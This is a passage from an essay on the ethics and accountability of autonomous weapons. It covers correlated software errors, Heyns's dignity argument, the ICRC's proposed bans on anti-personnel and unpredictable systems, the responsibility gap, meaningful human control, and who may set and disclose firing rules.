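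Even an accurate average error rate doesn't show how often many errors will happen at once. Suppose 100 crews each meet one puzzling aircraft on the same night. If each has a 3% chance of wrongly shooting it down, and their errors are independent, they will destroy three aircraft on average, and more than ten on fewer than one night in 1,000. Now suppose 100 machines running the same software replace the crews. The software makes no mistakes on 99 nights out of 100, but on the remaining night it misreads some unusual condition and every machine fires, destroying all 100 aircraft. The machines' average is one aircraft a night, a third of the crews' average.

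Real software would rarely fail so completely. Human crews also share training and false reports, so their errors are not fully independent either. Still, a government that fears an accidental war might reasonably prefer the higher average. It could also avoid the choice by installing different software on different ships, though this would cost more.

A weapon could obey the law and every rule its makers wrote and still kill more bystanders than a careful soldier would. CNA cites an early study, far too old to describe today's cars, in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. They obeyed every traffic rule but did not anticipate other people's bad driving.

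### The case for judging each attack

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, accepted that machines might one day save many lives by choosing targets better than people do. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argued that states should reject fully autonomous killing even if they did.

Heyns starts from the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. He draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that people have no authority to kill without thinking about it and so cannot give that authority to a machine. Whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides to kill "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature orders death for everyone guilty of a certain crime and judges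 cannot consider the person in front of them. Human rights bodies widely regard such penalties as a violation of the right to life.

He adds that such a weapon treats its victim as an object to destroy, and the victim cannot appeal to anyone's mercy. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. The ICRC's blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) similarly objects that although someone may have authorised the weapon's use, nobody is conscious of the death when it happens.

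These writers have a point about mercy, but the comparison with the death penalty is weaker. A prisoner in a courtroom threatens nobody, and the judge has time to consider the case. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters because of their status, without weighing each one's merits. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and never see the people they hit. If a killing is arbitrary whenever nobody has considered the individual, much of ordinary warfare is arbitrary too. Sharkey (2018) reviews the dispute over dignity and concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against it in several ways but are not unique in this. She advises opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

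Heyns anticipated some of this. He conceded that people under attack often have no real chance of appealing to the enemy, but thought it mattered that they could still hope to. He also required human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not over every shot. A commander who has studied a particular enemy position and decides to attack it might meet this requirement even if a machine times the shots, but one who releases drones over a district to hunt for whoever is there would not.

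The hardest case for Heyns is one where protecting dignity means more deaths. Suppose soldiers attacking a village would wrongly kill ten people and machines only five. Heyns would still choose the soldiers, because he thinks the law protects a dignified life and not mere survival. But the five additional victims, whom nobody consulted, might well have preferred to live. Refusing to use the machines is easier to defend when the casualty estimates are doubtful, as they usually are.

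Other versions of the dignity argument avoid this difficulty by focusing on the people who use the weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter from a Leiden thesis, argues that the wrong lies in the living giving up their responsibility to think about complex moral decisions. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that autonomous weapons can dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine. This is partly a prediction about how armies will behave. If it is correct, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack could still lead to more deaths, because its users would attack more often.

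In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz treats the relationship between people as central to responsibility. For her, being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect, as fellow humans rather than data points. She thinks work on "responsible AI" focuses too much on legal compliance, and that something lawful can still be wrong. She wants governments to ask whether their present course is likely to lead to a more violent future.

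Her demand allows some advance decisions. A captain who keeps the automatic mode off because a ferry is due has thought about its passengers as people, even though they will never meet. An engineer who adjusts a network to raise its average score has probably not thought about anyone in particular.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgement by describing a time when the author's own failed. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers, one of whom was nearly blinded by a ricochet. Ramos recalls telling his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

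Every report pointed the same way and he got it wrong, so his story does not show that a person decides better than a machine. He thinks software comparing the reports might have spotted a contradiction. But he wants software to inform the decision and a person to make it, because a soldier in close combat has to infer intentions from the whole situation. A figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Good advice from software could bring many of the benefits Anderson and Waxman hope for, if the soldier has time to consider it and does not simply defer to it.

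Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, but he objects to using them where soldiers and civilians are close together.

### A missile with nobody aboard

Most of these arguments are weak when the target is an anti-ship missile, because nobody is inside it. Heyns expressly limits his argument to the use of force against people.

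He does, however, discuss a German case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects. The court saw no such violation in shooting down an aircraft with nobody aboard, or one carrying only the attackers.

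The ruling supports Heyns's claim that saving more lives does not justify everything. It gives less support to his claim about machines. A human minister would have considered the particular airliner before giving the order, and the court still found this unacceptable because of who was aboard.

People can still die when a ship shoots at missiles. Debris may hit a fishing boat, or the supposed missile may be a jet, like the Tornado shot down in 2003. Heyns thought that bystanders killed by an autonomous weapon also lose their dignity. But he treated self-driving cars differently, because their makers design them to avoid harming people, whereas weapons exist to inflict deadly force. A gun that fires only at missiles seems closer to the car. Its designers want no human deaths, so the main moral question is how much risk they may impose on people nearby.

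This defence applies only if the weapon's rule excludes crewed aircraft. A navy cannot claim it merely because it meant to shoot at missiles.

### The Red Cross line between people and objects

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban two groups of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which the ICRC published on its law blog on 3 December, again calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty wording the ICRC had proposed in August would forbid any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any whose target profile represents people.

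The ICRC argued in its earlier position paper that a commander cannot judge in advance who will trigger such a weapon, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Legal status can also depend on motive, which no camera can detect. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the other side is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them for personal gain is not.

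A swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC also fears that police forces would acquire these weapons, although human rights law lets police use lethal force only as a last resort. It fears that criminals and armed groups would then acquire them too.

States have distinguished before between weapons used against people and weapons used against objects. A 1997 treaty bans landmines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people before anyone had used them in battle, while lasers for use against equipment remain legal. The ICRC thinks bans work best before a weapon is in use, and its position paper describes autonomous weapons as currently used against objects. The reported attack near Bakhmut suggests that it may already be late to ban their use against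 people.

The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but many of those objects have people inside.

| Target | How soon its legal status could change | Who dies in a correct attack | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Practically never | Nobody | Allow within limits |
| Warship, tank or fighter jet | Rarely, for instance if the crew surrenders | The crew | Allow within limits |
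| Truck that an army has borrowed | Within hours | Anyone aboard | Forbid |
| Soldier on foot | Within seconds | The soldier | Forbid |

The proposal's weak point is its treatment of crewed objects. One of the ICRC's examples of a lower-risk weapon recognises a type of military submarine by its sound and shape. Such a weapon could kill a hundred sailors, while a drone would not be allowed to kill one rifleman in an otherwise empty trench. If the objection is to letting a machine choose who dies, this distinction makes no sense. The bomber that Stigler spared would also have been a permitted target.

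The line between targeting people and targeting military objects is much easier to defend as a way of preventing mistakes than as a way of protecting dignity. A submarine is always a military object, and it sounds different from a merchant ship. A tank's crew can surrender, but the tank remains a military object. Like a speed limit, the proposed ban would be wrong in some cases but still useful, because an inspector could often check whether a weapon's list of targets includes people, but could not check whether the weapon respects dignity. Governments would do better to defend the ban as a way of preventing mistakes and admit that it leaves the moral problem of crewed targets unsolved.

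Another objection is that the ban would take away a useful defence, such as an automatic gun guarding a remote base against attackers on foot. But someone running at 5 metres a second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is longer than even the slower missile takes to reach a ship from the horizon. A human guard will therefore seldom face the shortage of time that justifies automatic fire at sea, but could still struggle against many attackers at once.

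The ICRC's other proposed ban may go too far. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable. That concern is strong for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack. It is weaker for the invented drone gun, whose network stays fixed between updates, especially if long trials show that it fires at fewer harmless aircraft than a hand-written rule would.

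### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

Unpredictable machines also raise the worry that nobody will be responsible for what they do. The courts' version of this problem concerns what a prosecutor can prove. The philosophers' version asks whether blaming anyone would be fair, even with all the evidence available. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, for learning machines in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

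1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully foresee.
3. Its users cannot foresee or control its behaviour either.
4. So for some of what the machine does, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

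It seems too strict to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Someone who releases a tiger in a park cannot foresee whom it will attack or control it afterwards, but is plainly responsible for the result. Knowing that one will lose control is a good reason not to act. But this reasoning applies only if the person knew about the danger and could have acted otherwise. An officer who deployed a system after receiving a false test report did not knowingly take that risk.

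The claim about foresight also fits some weapons better than others. It hardly applies to Phalanx and only partly to a fixed network that testers have studied well.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, since enemies owe each other at least that much respect. He argued that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned everyone of the weapon's limits, and they did not choose its targets, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander gave an order but did not choose whom the machine would attack, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would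 be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

His conclusion depends on how autonomous the machine is. He had in mind weapons that make their own choices for their own reasons, which a ship's gun does not do. His demand that someone be responsible for each death is also stricter than the standard people apply to older weapons. A shell that passed inspection may still have an undetectable flaw and fall on a house, and few would say that this makes artillery unethical. But most people would object if an army kept firing shells that nobody had inspected, and many arguments about the responsibility gap are really about that kind of neglect.

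### Human control as tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that do not require a person to approve each shot. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if an approaching ferry is a reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

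A contact mine fails to track its user's reasons, because it explodes under a ferry as readily as under a warship. A gun on the open sea can meet both conditions if its rule covers only missiles and the captain understands the settings. In the earlier anchorage example, the captain met both conditions at 08:00. By 11:45 control had lapsed, although nobody had touched the machine, because the airliners were an excellent reason not to fire and the system would not respond to that reason if one of their signals failed.

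This account is more useful for preventing an accountability gap than for filling one. It gives designers a goal and commanders a criterion for when to switch a weapon off. After a death for which no person meets the tracing condition, it shows only that someone should have met it.

None of the six people involved with the drone gun that shot down a light aircraft understood the whole system. A navy could solve this problem by appointing one officer for each weapon and refusing to field any update until that officer can explain what it changes. For most purposes, it would be enough for the officer to know which objects the network misidentifies, how often it errs and what nobody has tested, without understanding every weight.

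### Accepting the risk at activation

A simpler reply is that whoever switches on a weapon known to make mistakes is responsible for those mistakes. A captain who turns on a gun knowing that it will fire at one harmless aircraft in 10,000 has accepted that risk and must answer for the result, even though the captain could not foresee which aircraft it would be. People judge drivers who drive half asleep in much the same way.

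A person can be required to answer for a death without being guilty of it. If the risk was small and the threat serious, the captain may have an entirely good explanation, but relatives of the dead are still entitled to hear it. This distinction removes much of the apparent gap in responsibility, because people often feel that someone must answer for a death and then wrongly infer that someone must deserve punishment.

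The reply fails when the captain did not know the true risk or had no real choice. It is also weaker when many people each add a little of the risk. Suppose ten teams each build one part of a weapon, and each part adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of firing at a harmless aircraft. Every team had orders to stay below 1 in 500, so each did better than required. Together, the parts create about a 1-in-100 chance. No team accepted that risk, and the captain accepted it only if somebody added up the figures and passed them on.

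Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested in 2016 dividing responsibility by role, as engineers do with bridges. A public authority decides how often a weapon may fail, the makers have to meet that level, and soldiers have to use the weapon as intended. If someone dies even though everyone has done their part, nobody has acted wrongly, but the authority can still be asked why it tolerated that many failures. This approach works well with many contributors because one body is responsible for the overall failure rate. However, that body has to state a number, and the American directive, for example, does not give one.

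Esther Reed, a theologian at the University of Exeter, would go further when responsibility cannot be traced. She points out in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that decisions about a weapon extend from procurement to the review after a mission, so holding individual users to account will miss many of those decisions. She proposes "imputed accountability", which holds a person or institution accountable for a violation even if they did not commit it. Companies already answer for some workplace accidents in a similar way.

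Accountability can be imputed however many people contributed, because doing so does not require measuring each person's share. It would be unjust to imprison someone on this basis, but it is much fairer to make a minister resign or a ministry pay, since ministers accept the office knowing that they will answer for other people's mistakes. The person who answers should also have had the power to stop the weapon. Otherwise, the navy is only shifting blame to a more senior scapegoat. Reed does not expect states to agree easily to such a mechanism, and thinks much depends on whether they want accountability at all.

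### Who may set the rule

All these replies need someone with the authority to say how much risk is acceptable. Engineers know the error rates best, but nobody chose them to decide how many passengers a navy may endanger to protect its sailors. They still make that decision when they pick a threshold because it gives the best average score.

Officers know the place and the threat, and they answer to a chain of command, but their own lives and their crews' lives are at stake. A captain who values the crew's lives above strangers' lives will fire at a possible airliner on weaker evidence. That loyalty is understandable, but because of it, someone who is not aboard should decide how to weigh the lives. The captain can then choose speeds and ranges that fit the waters.

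Parliament can question ministers about such a choice, and voters can remove them. But a minister who signs a list of settings prepared by officials may not understand what it implies, so the officials should present the choice in terms of the people at risk. For example, they should ask the minister whether to accept a setting that may cause the system to destroy one airliner in so many months of use, rather than whether to approve "minimum speed 200".

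Legislatures are too slow to set speeds and ranges, but they can publicly decide which kinds of target a machine may attack and who may relax the limits in an emergency. They are the natural place to decide, for instance, whether a machine may ever fire automatically on crewed aircraft. A vote does not make every rule acceptable, however, as when Germany's parliament approved the law on hijacked airliners and the court still struck it down.

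Most of the people at risk also have no vote in the elections that give a government its mandate. The passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 could not vote for the American officials whose forces shot them down. Heyns was especially concerned about rich countries using autonomous weapons against poorer ones, and urged African states to participate fully in the debate. A government can cite its mandate to justify its rules to its own sailors, but it needs to offer foreigners something else, such as treaty limits that their own governments helped to write, or compensation that does not depend on its goodwill.

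### Secret rules

Navies have a good reason to hide their settings, since an enemy who knew them could evade them. But people cannot object to a rule they have never seen, and a government can also use military secrecy to hide a careless choice.

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, argued in 1999 that a democracy may keep a policy secret only if it has openly debated and decided what kinds of thing to keep secret, and why. For a ship's gun, the government could keep the speed limit secret but publish the types of target, the office that approves the settings and the number of wrongful engagements, none of which would help an enemy much. A legislative committee with security clearances could inspect the secret settings, but its members could not tell voters what they had found and might come to identify with the navy they were meant to check.

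People near a warship also need to know how to avoid looking like a target. In the 1980s the United States published notices asking aircraft near its ships in the Gulf to listen for radio calls and identify themselves. Flight 655 did not answer the Vincennes, but most of the ship's calls went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. Publishing a warning does not excuse a navy for firing at people who could not follow it.

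Once a navy has replaced a system, it could also release the old settings and the reasons for them, except for settings that its newer weapons still use. Relatives would learn what risk the officers had accepted, and legislators could ask whether the current settings are any safer.
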